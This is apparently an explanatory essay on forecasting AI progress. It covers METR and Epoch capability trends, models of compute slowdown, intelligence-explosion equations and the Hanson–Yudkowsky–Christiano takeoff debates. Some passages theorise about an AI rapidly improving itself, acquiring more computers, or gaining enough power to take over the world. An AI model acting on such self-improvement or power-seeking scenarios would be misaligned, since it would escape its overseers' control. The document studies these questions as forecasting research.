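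That argument holds only if the error stays constant. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks barely get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but their finding makes it harder to say what a doubling means.

### How Epoch combines benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions. Most benchmarks are informative for only a few years, because at first every model scores near zero and later every good model scores near 100%. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale.

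The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They gave every model a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues estimate the capability of GPT-4 at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2.1 and slope 4, the formula predicts scores of 12%, 49% and 90%. An easier benchmark would separate GPT-4 from its predecessors but give GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 nearly the same score.

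A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the real scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test still get comparable numbers if other models and tests link them. Only differences in capability affect the scores, so the researchers had to choose a zero point. They used the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning. Epoch rescales the numbers for its published index.

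The frontier of this scale rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67, and the rise was roughly a straight line. As with METR's method, neither time nor compute enters the fit. The two measures also agree well. Ho and colleagues could predict a model's time horizon from its capability score with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Their conversion formula is

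time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

so a gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, which corresponds to a doubling every four months. A straight line on one measure is therefore an exponential on the other, and the shape of "the" capability curve depends partly on the scale.

The agreement between the two trends is good evidence that neither is just a product of one group's choices, although both draw on many of the same models. A single score for a whole model also leaves out some of its specialisation. For instance, Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

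### What the two series show

METR refitted its trend in January 2026 with more tasks and more models. Dror Poleg, who tracks METR's results file, lists slightly different fits based on data up to April 2026.

| Fit | Models released | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| January 2026 | From 2019 | About 196 days | 3.6-fold |
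| January 2026 | From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026 | From 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| April 2026 | From 2019 | About 188 days | 3.8-fold |
| April 2026 | From 2023 | About 129 days | 7.1-fold |

The January figures fit poorly with a single steady exponential, because growth is faster when measured from later starting dates. The original paper had already found o3 above the long-run line, but it had few recent models to go on. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the refit, described the recent pace as a doubling about every 3.5 months.

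The best ECI score also began to rise faster. Epoch reported, using data up to December 2025, that it had risen by roughly 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. That implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

A defender of the steady curve can reply that growth has been close to exponential within each period, and that a trend whose slope has changed once in several years is still useful. That seems fair for forecasts a year ahead, but longer forecasts depend heavily on the choice of slope. METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Reaching a working month of 167 hours takes 3.8 more doublings, which would be complete in spring 2028 if the horizon doubles every 207 days, in mid-2027 if it doubles every 131 days, and in January 2027 if it doubles every 89 days.

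The measurements have also become less certain. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that stops a statistical fit from following noise too closely. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is only a third of a doubling, or one to two months of progress. A bigger problem is that by early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the models fail, and it needs plenty of these to locate a model's 50% point. Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range is 3.7 doublings, or 16 months of progress at the 131-day rate. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

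Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. It included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that need judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

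Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information in reporting that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If those second-hand figures are right, they fit the recent trend. The increase from 12 hours in February to about 40 hours with Astra's release in September is 1.7 doublings, or one every four months, though the two measurements used different tasks.

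Epoch's newest results are also high. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166, just behind Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which shared the lead. In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above the pre-Astra trend for reasoning models. Epoch had scored Astra at 167 in September, so the record rose in two months by about as much as the earlier trend would add in six. One release does not establish a new trend, and scores from different editions of the index may not be strictly comparable. Epoch has also changed how it calculates them. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a new statistical model with better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

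Capability growth may have accelerated further inside one company. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data that autumn and found that the company's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's caution that the index measures easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

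In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the energy investor and writer Ramez Naam says he thinks the exaggeration is large. He compares METR's chart with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI at work. The length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% success, he writes, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted. Four months is a short period, and real work is hard to score consistently. But if Naam is right, a steady trend on tests is a poor guide to when AI will be able to do a researcher's job.

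### Why growth might be steady

Research is full of accidents, so a smooth curve needs explaining. One explanation is that progress consists of many advances whose effects multiply. Kurzweil's appendix gives examples from computing: a better type of circuit, more efficient wiring on the chip, a processor that starts one instruction before finishing the last, and a faster algorithm. Each multiplies the speed of computation independently of the others.

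Multiplying factors is the same as adding their logarithms, and a sum of many small independent amounts varies little relative to its size. If a field makes 100 independent advances a year, each adding 0.01 on average to the logarithm of capability with a standard deviation of 0.01, the yearly gain averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of only 0.1. A field that relied on four large advances a year, each adding 0.25 on average with a standard deviation of 0.25, would have the same average gain but a standard deviation of 0.5, so its curve would look much more jagged.

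AI progress has several sources. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that software contributed 0.30 units a year to capability and compute 0.27, so a bad year for one need not stop growth. But averaging smooths growth only when advances are independent. If a new training method improves many systems at once, or a chip shortage holds back every laboratory, the whole field speeds up or slows down. The METR and Epoch series both steepened at around the same time, which suggests that something like this happened in 2024.

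The other explanation is rising investment. If ideas get harder to find, a fixed number of researchers with a fixed number of chips will produce slower and slower percentage growth. Exponential growth in researchers and chips can offset this and keep the growth rate constant. On this account, growth is steady because budgets keep growing, and it will stay steady only as long as they do.

Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Ten more years at that rate would make the quarterly additions more than 9,000 times as large. Better chips would supply part of the increase, but companies would need more money, electricity and factories for the rest, and at some point they won't be able to get enough.

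### What happens if compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what this would do to METR's trend. In their model the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, A × C, where A stands for algorithmic efficiency and C for training compute. Efficiency improves according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The constant λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. (This β has nothing to do with the one in METR's logistic curve.)

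Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. This rate settles to a constant only when the numerator and denominator grow equally fast. Writing g for the growth rate, that means β × g(A) = λ × g(E), so g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E). The growth rate of efficiency is therefore proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute.

The horizon's growth rate is some factor γ times the combined growth rates of training compute and efficiency. If training and experimental compute grow together at a rate g, the result is

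g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Since the time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, γ must have been roughly constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant using two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. On logarithmic scales, the plot of horizon against compute was close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.906, though the largest models fell somewhat below it. Adjusting for models that had too little training data for their size raised the R² to 0.949. The researchers call the evidence limited because it comes from only two families and most of the horizons are estimates from other benchmarks.

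They then used OpenAI's forecast of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. The slowdown moves the projected date for AI to reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029, under the simple trend, to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the doublings they require happen after it begins. Suppose the horizon doubles every 7 months for two years and every 14 months after that. A milestone three doublings away still arrives after 21 months, with no delay. A milestone six doublings away takes 60 months instead of 42, and one nine doublings away takes 102 instead of 63.

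These dates are illustrations. Whitfill and colleagues started from the old seven-month doubling time, and a faster trend would let AI pass more milestones before compute growth slows. OpenAI's spending plans may also change. The proportional relationship is more useful than the dates because anyone can put a different compute forecast into the same equation.

The paper openly relies on the strong assumption that experimental compute is the only input limiting algorithmic research. It also sketches a version that includes researchers' labour, which gives the same answer if growth in labour slows along with growth in compute. That is plausible while people do the research, since companies that can't afford more chips will probably hire fewer researchers. If AI systems do the research, labour could keep rising after hiring stops, and a slowdown in compute would no longer cause a proportional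 slowdown in capability.

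## The case that machines designing machines will bend the curve upward

If AI systems take over AI research, the amount of research done will depend on how good the systems already are, so each improvement will lead to more research. Writers since the 1950s have argued that progress would then speed up, and some have put the argument into equations.

### Good's argument

An early version comes from a lecture at IBM. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, wrote that once engineers had a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could put it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly occur. His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which writers date to 1965 or 1966, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. His argument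 there has five steps:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Each better machine is also a better designer, and it always gains enough from this to keep the process going.
5. There will therefore be an intelligence explosion, which will leave human intelligence far behind.

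Step 3 follows from the first two steps and the definition. Good's claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow includes step 4, but his famous paragraph gives no reason to believe that step. Step 4 is close to what Chalmers later called the proportionality thesis. A machine might be far better than people at design, yet its successor might take a thousand times as much work.

In the 1959 lecture Good also argued that the change would be abrupt. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", so very little time would pass between having no very good machine and having many excellent ones. That premise was wrong, since AI systems were useful for years before they could do much research, but the five steps don't depend on it.

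### Solomonoff's equations

Ray Solomonoff, who helped found the mathematical theory of machine learning, turned the feedback into a model of computing costs. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. x is the computing power that a dollar buys, which starts at 1. R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers, and A is a constant (not capability, as in the basic growth equation). In the first equation, money buys artificial researchers, who get cheaper as x rises. In the second, the percentage growth rate of x is proportional to the number of researchers.

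Solomonoff took computing power per dollar to double every four years when people did all the work, so A is (ln 2)/4, or 0.173. Once the machines match the human community, c is 2 and a doubling takes two years. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

When c is large, the c² term dominates and the curve behaves like the basic equation with p = 2. The curve reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive R. An R of 1 means spending enough each year to buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff calculated that c would then become infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it would take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51, so cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the singularity by only about 17 years. Solving the equation directly gives times about a tenth of a year shorter than Solomonoff's.

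Solomonoff thought that R = 0.1 was a realistic case, with $10 million a year going to machines when machines equivalent to the human community cost $100 million. The community then takes 5.3 years to double and 9.8 years to grow tenfold, but it reaches a hundred times its original size after 10.9 years, about six weeks before the singularity, when the equations make its size infinite. He took this infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, though he still thought a hundredfold increase very likely. He compared its effect to a century of inventions, from aeroplanes to lasers, arriving in one year.

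Ord gives a simpler version. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double computing speed. They now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes them one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

The tenth doubling would take 34 hours, in which nobody could build a chip factory. Even before factories become a problem, the sum assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. The outcome changes a great deal if each one takes more than the last:

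| Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Length of successive doublings, in years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Infinite after 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | Infinite after 8 years |
| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential growth |
| 3 times as much | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | Growth slows |

Every row includes the feedback loop. Whether it produces an explosion depends on how quickly the research gets harder, which is the issue in Good's step 4.

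Solomonoff knew that cheaper computing had so far depended on radically new technologies, such as transistors and integrated circuits. He expected more of them, but admitted that he had only faith, based on past performance, that they would be discovered. In an afterthought to the paper, he gave a reason growth might be faster. Scientists can share only what they can put into words, but the parts of one large machine could share everything. A machine with n times the capacity might therefore be much more than n times as productive.

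### Moravec's refinements

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, started from the assumption that each additional unit of knowledge W multiplies computer speed V by a fixed factor, so that V = e^W. If a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady rate, then W = t and V = e^t, which is ordinary exponential growth. If computers create the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, then

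dW/dt = V = e^W, so V = 1/(1 − t)

and speed becomes infinite at t = 1. Kurzweil's first pair of equations contains the same loop but makes speed proportional to knowledge, and it gives only exponential growth. The two models differ in how much speed each new piece of knowledge brings, which nobody can settle by mathematics.

Moravec later found that speed does not have to grow exponentially with knowledge for a singularity to occur. In Ord's example, the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first and takes 1/n² years to design its successor. All the generations together take 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

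Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved the basic growth equation with k = 1 and the exponent written as (n + 1)/n. A curve that starts at 1 becomes infinite at t = n, so an exponent of 1.01 puts the singularity at t = 100. With an exponent that close to 1, some limit outside the equation would probably take effect before then.

Hal Finney soon objected to the 1999 version. A mailing-list post, *Re: Hans Moravec*, quotes him as doubting that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power, because of diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating so many computers. He may be right, but these problems might only delay Moravec's singularity. If quadrupling computer speed merely doubles the rate of discovery, Moravec's equation still reaches infinity, at t = 2. The assumption that V = e^W is more doubtful, because it requires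 each unit of knowledge to multiply speed by the same factor forever.

### Vinge and the failure of forecasts

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that animals often solve problems no faster than natural selection can, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines that ran such trials at much higher speeds to bring a comparable jump, and to build still more intelligent machines on a still shorter time scale.

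Vinge called this point a singularity because he thought that beyond it "our models must be discarded". If he was right, Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations can't be trusted beyond it. But Vinge relied on the steady improvement of hardware to estimate when the singularity would come, so he accepted the predictability claim only up to that point.

He was probably right that people could not predict what much more intelligent machines would invent, but they could still predict some things. A weak chess player cannot foresee a grandmaster's moves but can predict that the grandmaster will win. Similarly, people can predict that machines of any intelligence will need energy and materials.

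Vinge also said that if he was wrong, hardware improvement would level off because designers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. He distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a humanlike mind running faster, from "strong" superhumanity, a better kind of mind, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would ever add up to a human insight. Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations measure the speed and quantity of thinking, but not whether any of it is good enough.

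### Returns on thinking about thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky rephrased step 4 as a question about investment. Someone does intellectual work to make a mind larger, faster or better designed, and the improved mind then does more intellectual work. He calls the gain the return on cognitive reinvestment.

He illustrates it with the first nuclear pile, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in a pile leads to k new neutrons on average, and the reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. With the same k from prompt neutrons alone, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of growth depends on how soon the returns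 arrive as well as on how large they are.

Yudkowsky sketches three possibilities for AI:

- If k is below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose w units of work produce a gain of only log w. With logarithms to base 10, 1,000 units of work produce a gain of 3, and reinvesting that gain raises it to just 3.0013.
- If k is slightly above 1, AI makes the whole economy grow faster, but gradually. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, with whom he had a long public debate.
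- If k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly, an AI can rewrite its software or acquire more computers, and improve enormously before anyone has to build a chip factory.

Yudkowsky supports the last possibility with evidence from human evolution. If gains in intelligence needed exponentially more effort, each step should have taken evolution far longer than the one before. But getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He adds that people have never been able to use what they gained from agriculture or science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make the equivalent changes to itself, so he expects its growth curve to be much steeper than ours.

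This is some evidence that better minds don't always become drastically harder to produce. It is weak evidence about AI, though, because we can't infer how much intelligence each step added from the intervals between three kinds of hominid, and natural selection improves brains very differently from an engineer. It also has the flaw that Shulman and Bostrom found in the evolutionary argument for AI, which is that any species able to ask the question must descend from ancestors whose brains kept improving. Yudkowsky himself calls his short version of the evidence "incredibly oversimplified".

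His two considerations concern different things. The fossil record is about how hard improvement is, and the ability to reinvest is about how much effort goes into it. Nick Bostrom separated them in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort applied to a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. As long as people supply the effort, its amount depends mostly on budgets. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point after which the system's own work drives most of its improvement.

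Suppose that after crossover, optimisation power is proportional to the system's intelligence I. If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of change is proportional to I and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the two cancel and growth is linear. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate is proportional to I² and growth is singular. A defender of singular growth must therefore expect either that improvement gets easier or that optimisation power grows faster than intelligence. The ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance doesn't show which case is likely, but using it requires people to state their assumptions.

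### Copies of researchers

Optimisation power could grow much faster than the intelligence of any one system, because companies can copy software. Solomonoff noticed that training the first very intelligent machine would be expensive and the second one cheap, since it could receive the first one's memory. Most current versions of the argument start from this point. They require only a machine that can do an AI researcher's job, not one that outdoes people at everything.

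*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known recent statement of this case. Its authors come from universities and AI companies and include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper estimates how many artificial researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of text) a day. In a test of AI research skills, models generated about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people employed by the leading companies.

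The estimate assumes that AI systems with expert ability would cost no more to run than today's. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. But if it took a thousand copies to do the work of one good researcher, the central estimate would still be equivalent to adding 20,000 good researchers.

### Three feedback loops

In their 2025 paper *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three loops that such a workforce could drive. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods. In the chip-design loop, AI designs chips that can each do more computing. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories, which make more chips.

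The feedback loops differ most in how long one cycle takes. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware usually has to wait years for manufacturing and construction. In Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, software gains are like prompt neutrons and new factories are like delayed ones. Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations describe hardware improvement but leave out manufacturing delays, so they make a hardware loop look as fast as a software one.

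The software loop has to work with existing chips and will end when researchers run out of better algorithms. The production loop starts slowly but could continue for as long as there are materials, energy and factory sites. The loops can also reinforce each other. Later work by Davidson and other economists, which Chan and colleagues cite, found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause explosive growth even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

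### Research-speed multipliers

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, quantifies the software loop with a progress multiplier, which compares the speed of algorithmic progress with and without AI help. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in a week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI.

*AI 2027* forecasts that AI will multiply the speed of AI research by about 5 when it can do the work of the best human programmers, 25 when it can do the work of the best AI researchers, 250 when it is far better than those researchers, and 2,000 when it is far better than people at every intellectual task. The scenario reaches all four points during 2027. Research that would take people ten years takes about five months at a multiplier of 25 and about two weeks at 250.

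The multipliers are judgments about systems that did not yet exist, and they apply only to algorithms. In the 2025 estimate mentioned earlier, software added 0.30 units of capability a year and compute added 0.27. If software progress became five times as fast and compute grew as before, total growth would rise from 0.57 units a year to 1.77, or about three times as fast. The restriction to algorithms matters less at high multipliers, because software then supplies nearly all the progress.

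Getting a date from the multipliers also requires estimating how long each stage would take people on their own. If the estimate for a stage is ten times too low, that stage will take ten times as long as forecast, even if the multiplier is right. Nobody has experience of the later stages, so those estimates are much less certain than the ones for programming.

### What the 2026 paper claims

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They focus on the software loop, in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce and that workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it further.

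To see how fast this might go, they assume full automation and a workforce proportional to software quality A, and they average estimates from three fields of AI research. Doubling A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the speed of research by 2^1.40. But it also makes further ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^1.01. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so p in the basic equation is 1.39.

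Each doubling of A therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before, whereas in Ord's version of Solomonoff's model it takes 50% as long. Chan and colleagues start with a doubling time of 4.5 months:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After these nine doublings, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what once took a year takes about five weeks. If the doublings continued in the same way, the equation would give an infinite value about two months later. The paper rejects that result because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and there is a limit to how fast hardware can run.

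The figure of 1.40 is suspect because it implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of research by 2.6. Economists usually expect less than a doubling, since researchers duplicate one another's work. Chan and colleagues note that compute was growing rapidly in the same period, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. Replacing 1.40 with 1 would remove the acceleration, though the other figure might change too. For two of the three fields, the plausible values for the return to research (r) include some below 1, where progress would fade.

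The paper also discusses several frictions besides diminishing returns:

- **Compute and data.** Limited evidence suggests that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must. Data is less of a problem where AI can check its own work quickly, as in programming, than in biology.
- **Tasks that are hard to automate.** Fast automation elsewhere might make up for them, but there are no data on which tasks will remain or how much they will hold up the rest.
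- **Slow processes.** A training run can take three months or more. Developers might avoid some of the delay by improving the same model repeatedly after its initial training, but how far that can go is unclear.

The paper makes stronger claims about automation than about an explosion. It predicts that AI systems will do most AI research within a few years and treats full automation in that time as a serious possibility. It calls the evidence for an explosion preliminary and sometimes mixed, and gives no probability. Many prominent researchers signed the paper, which shows that they take the possibility seriously but does not independently confirm the model. Davidson is one of the authors, and others work for companies trying to automate AI research.

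According to Chan and colleagues, automation has not yet raised productivity enough to cause an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching that level. Measuring how close they are would require figures that mostly only the AI companies have, including how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

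## The case for gradual change without a sudden jump

People who expect gradual change usually accept that AI will speed up AI research, but they doubt that the results will arrive all at once or belong to one group. They expect slightly weaker systems to come first and to change the economy before anyone builds a machine far more capable than people.

### One project or many

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, in posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. "Foom" was their word for a generally intelligent AI improving its own capabilities very quickly. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a project builds an AI that is better than its makers at designing AI, and within weeks or even hours the AI improves itself so much that nobody can compete with it.

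According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to develop more like the Industrial Revolution, with various people improving various technologies over decades or longer. Each advance would give others something to build on, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways.

Whether one project can pull far ahead depends largely on the size of each improvement. If good AI takes a thousand improvements, each worth half a per cent, a team that keeps twenty of them secret has a lead of about 10%. If it takes only five, each worth a factor of three, a team that keeps one secret is three times ahead. Hanson thought that useful improvements were mostly small and numerous, so any project would need what others had found and would benefit from trading for it. Yudkowsky gave more weight to a few deep insights, and an AI that can redesign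 itself has less need to trade for improvements.

Developments since then give both Yudkowsky and Hanson some support. A few general methods, scaled up, now do work that once seemed to need a separate program for every subject. By 2021 Yudkowsky thought reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own predictions had been. In Hanson's favor, the methods spread quickly between companies, and on the latest Epoch scores OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are within roughly half a year of one another.

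That closeness is weaker evidence about a period when AI does the research. Human researchers spread ideas by publishing papers and changing jobs. A company whose AI makes the discoveries could keep both the system and the discoveries to itself.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's idea of a whole economy speeding up together comes from his work on very long-run growth. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted two million years of estimated world output with a few exponential curves, which he called growth modes. He gave these rounded figures later, in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*:

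| Mode | Began | Output doubles every | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | A few million years ago | 250,000 years | |
| Farming | About 10,000 years ago | 1,000 years | 250 times |
| Industry | A few hundred years ago | 15 years | 67 times |

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson used a doubling time of 900 years for farming, which makes the last speed-up 60-fold. If the next one is also 60-fold, the world economy will double every three months, or about every three weeks if it is 250-fold.

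Hanson also estimated when the next change would come and how long it would take. Each growth mode multiplied world output by a few hundred, or about eight doublings, before the next one replaced it. Eight doublings of 15 years take 120 years, so in *Flexible Law Wins* he called the next transition overdue. The earlier jumps took less than a quarter of the old doubling time, and a quarter of 15 years is about four. He therefore expected the economy to take about five years to go from its present growth rate to doubling every few weeks or less.

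Hanson wrote in his 2000 paper that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within a century. His caution is justified because there are only two jumps to generalise from, and one was about four times as large as the other. They also differed in kind. On his estimates, farming largely replaced hunting, while industry complemented farming, which made the Industrial Revolution smoother. We can't tell from the growth figures alone which pattern AI would follow, or whether AI will cause the next jump at all.

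An economy that doubled every three weeks would grow more than 100,000-fold in a year, which is not gradual in the everyday sense. Hanson disagrees with Yudkowsky about who would take part in that growth. He noted that some places gained an advantage by adopting farming or industry first, but he expected growth to come from a whole economy of firms trading with one another, with no single project leaving the rest behind.

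### Christiano's four-year doubling

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a case for gradual change that relies less on ancient history. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he expected a "slow" takeoff, which he defined as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

Christiano argued that a somewhat worse version of a machine is easier to build, so someone will usually build it earlier. If the worse version is nearly as useful, it will already have had a large effect by the time the better one arrives. Investors have a reason to fund the worse version first. If a company can raise some amount of money to train an AI that could take over the world, another company could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained a weaker AI that still transformed the world, and made enormous profits for six months.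 Christiano thought the history of technology mostly fitted this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

"Slow" is a misleading name for Christiano's slow takeoff. To double in four years, world output must grow 19% a year, about six times the recent rate of 3%. AI Impacts compares his definition with those in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a moderate one lasts months or years. Christiano's slow takeoff could easily count as moderate by Bostrom's definition.

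*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, illustrates how abrupt a slow takeoff could be. Suppose AI can do anything people can do, and its total output triples every year. In this table, human output stays fixed at 100, and AI output reaches that level in year 0.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
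| −3 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| −2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| −1 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 1 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the four years before year 0, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. The takeoff is therefore slow by Christiano's definition. Yet in year −2 the economy is growing at 7%, a rate that some developing countries have kept up for years, and by year 1 it has doubled in twelve months.

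If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was an eighth of human output. Over the four years before that, AI would add about 12% to output on top of ordinary growth. This is far short of a doubling, so the takeoff would count as fast. Under these assumptions, the line between slow and fast takeoff is at roughly threefold annual growth in AI output.

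### Do weaker systems have weaker effects?

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay almost line by line, and the two then discussed it. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), shows that they agreed on more than their conclusions suggest. Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI will nearly always come before a very powerful one, but he denied that the earlier AI will have nearly as much effect.

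He argued that technologies often have thresholds. Nobody released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their aeroplane were not slightly slower versions of it. He also returned to the nuclear pile, where a tiny change in design can decide whether the reaction dies out or keeps growing.

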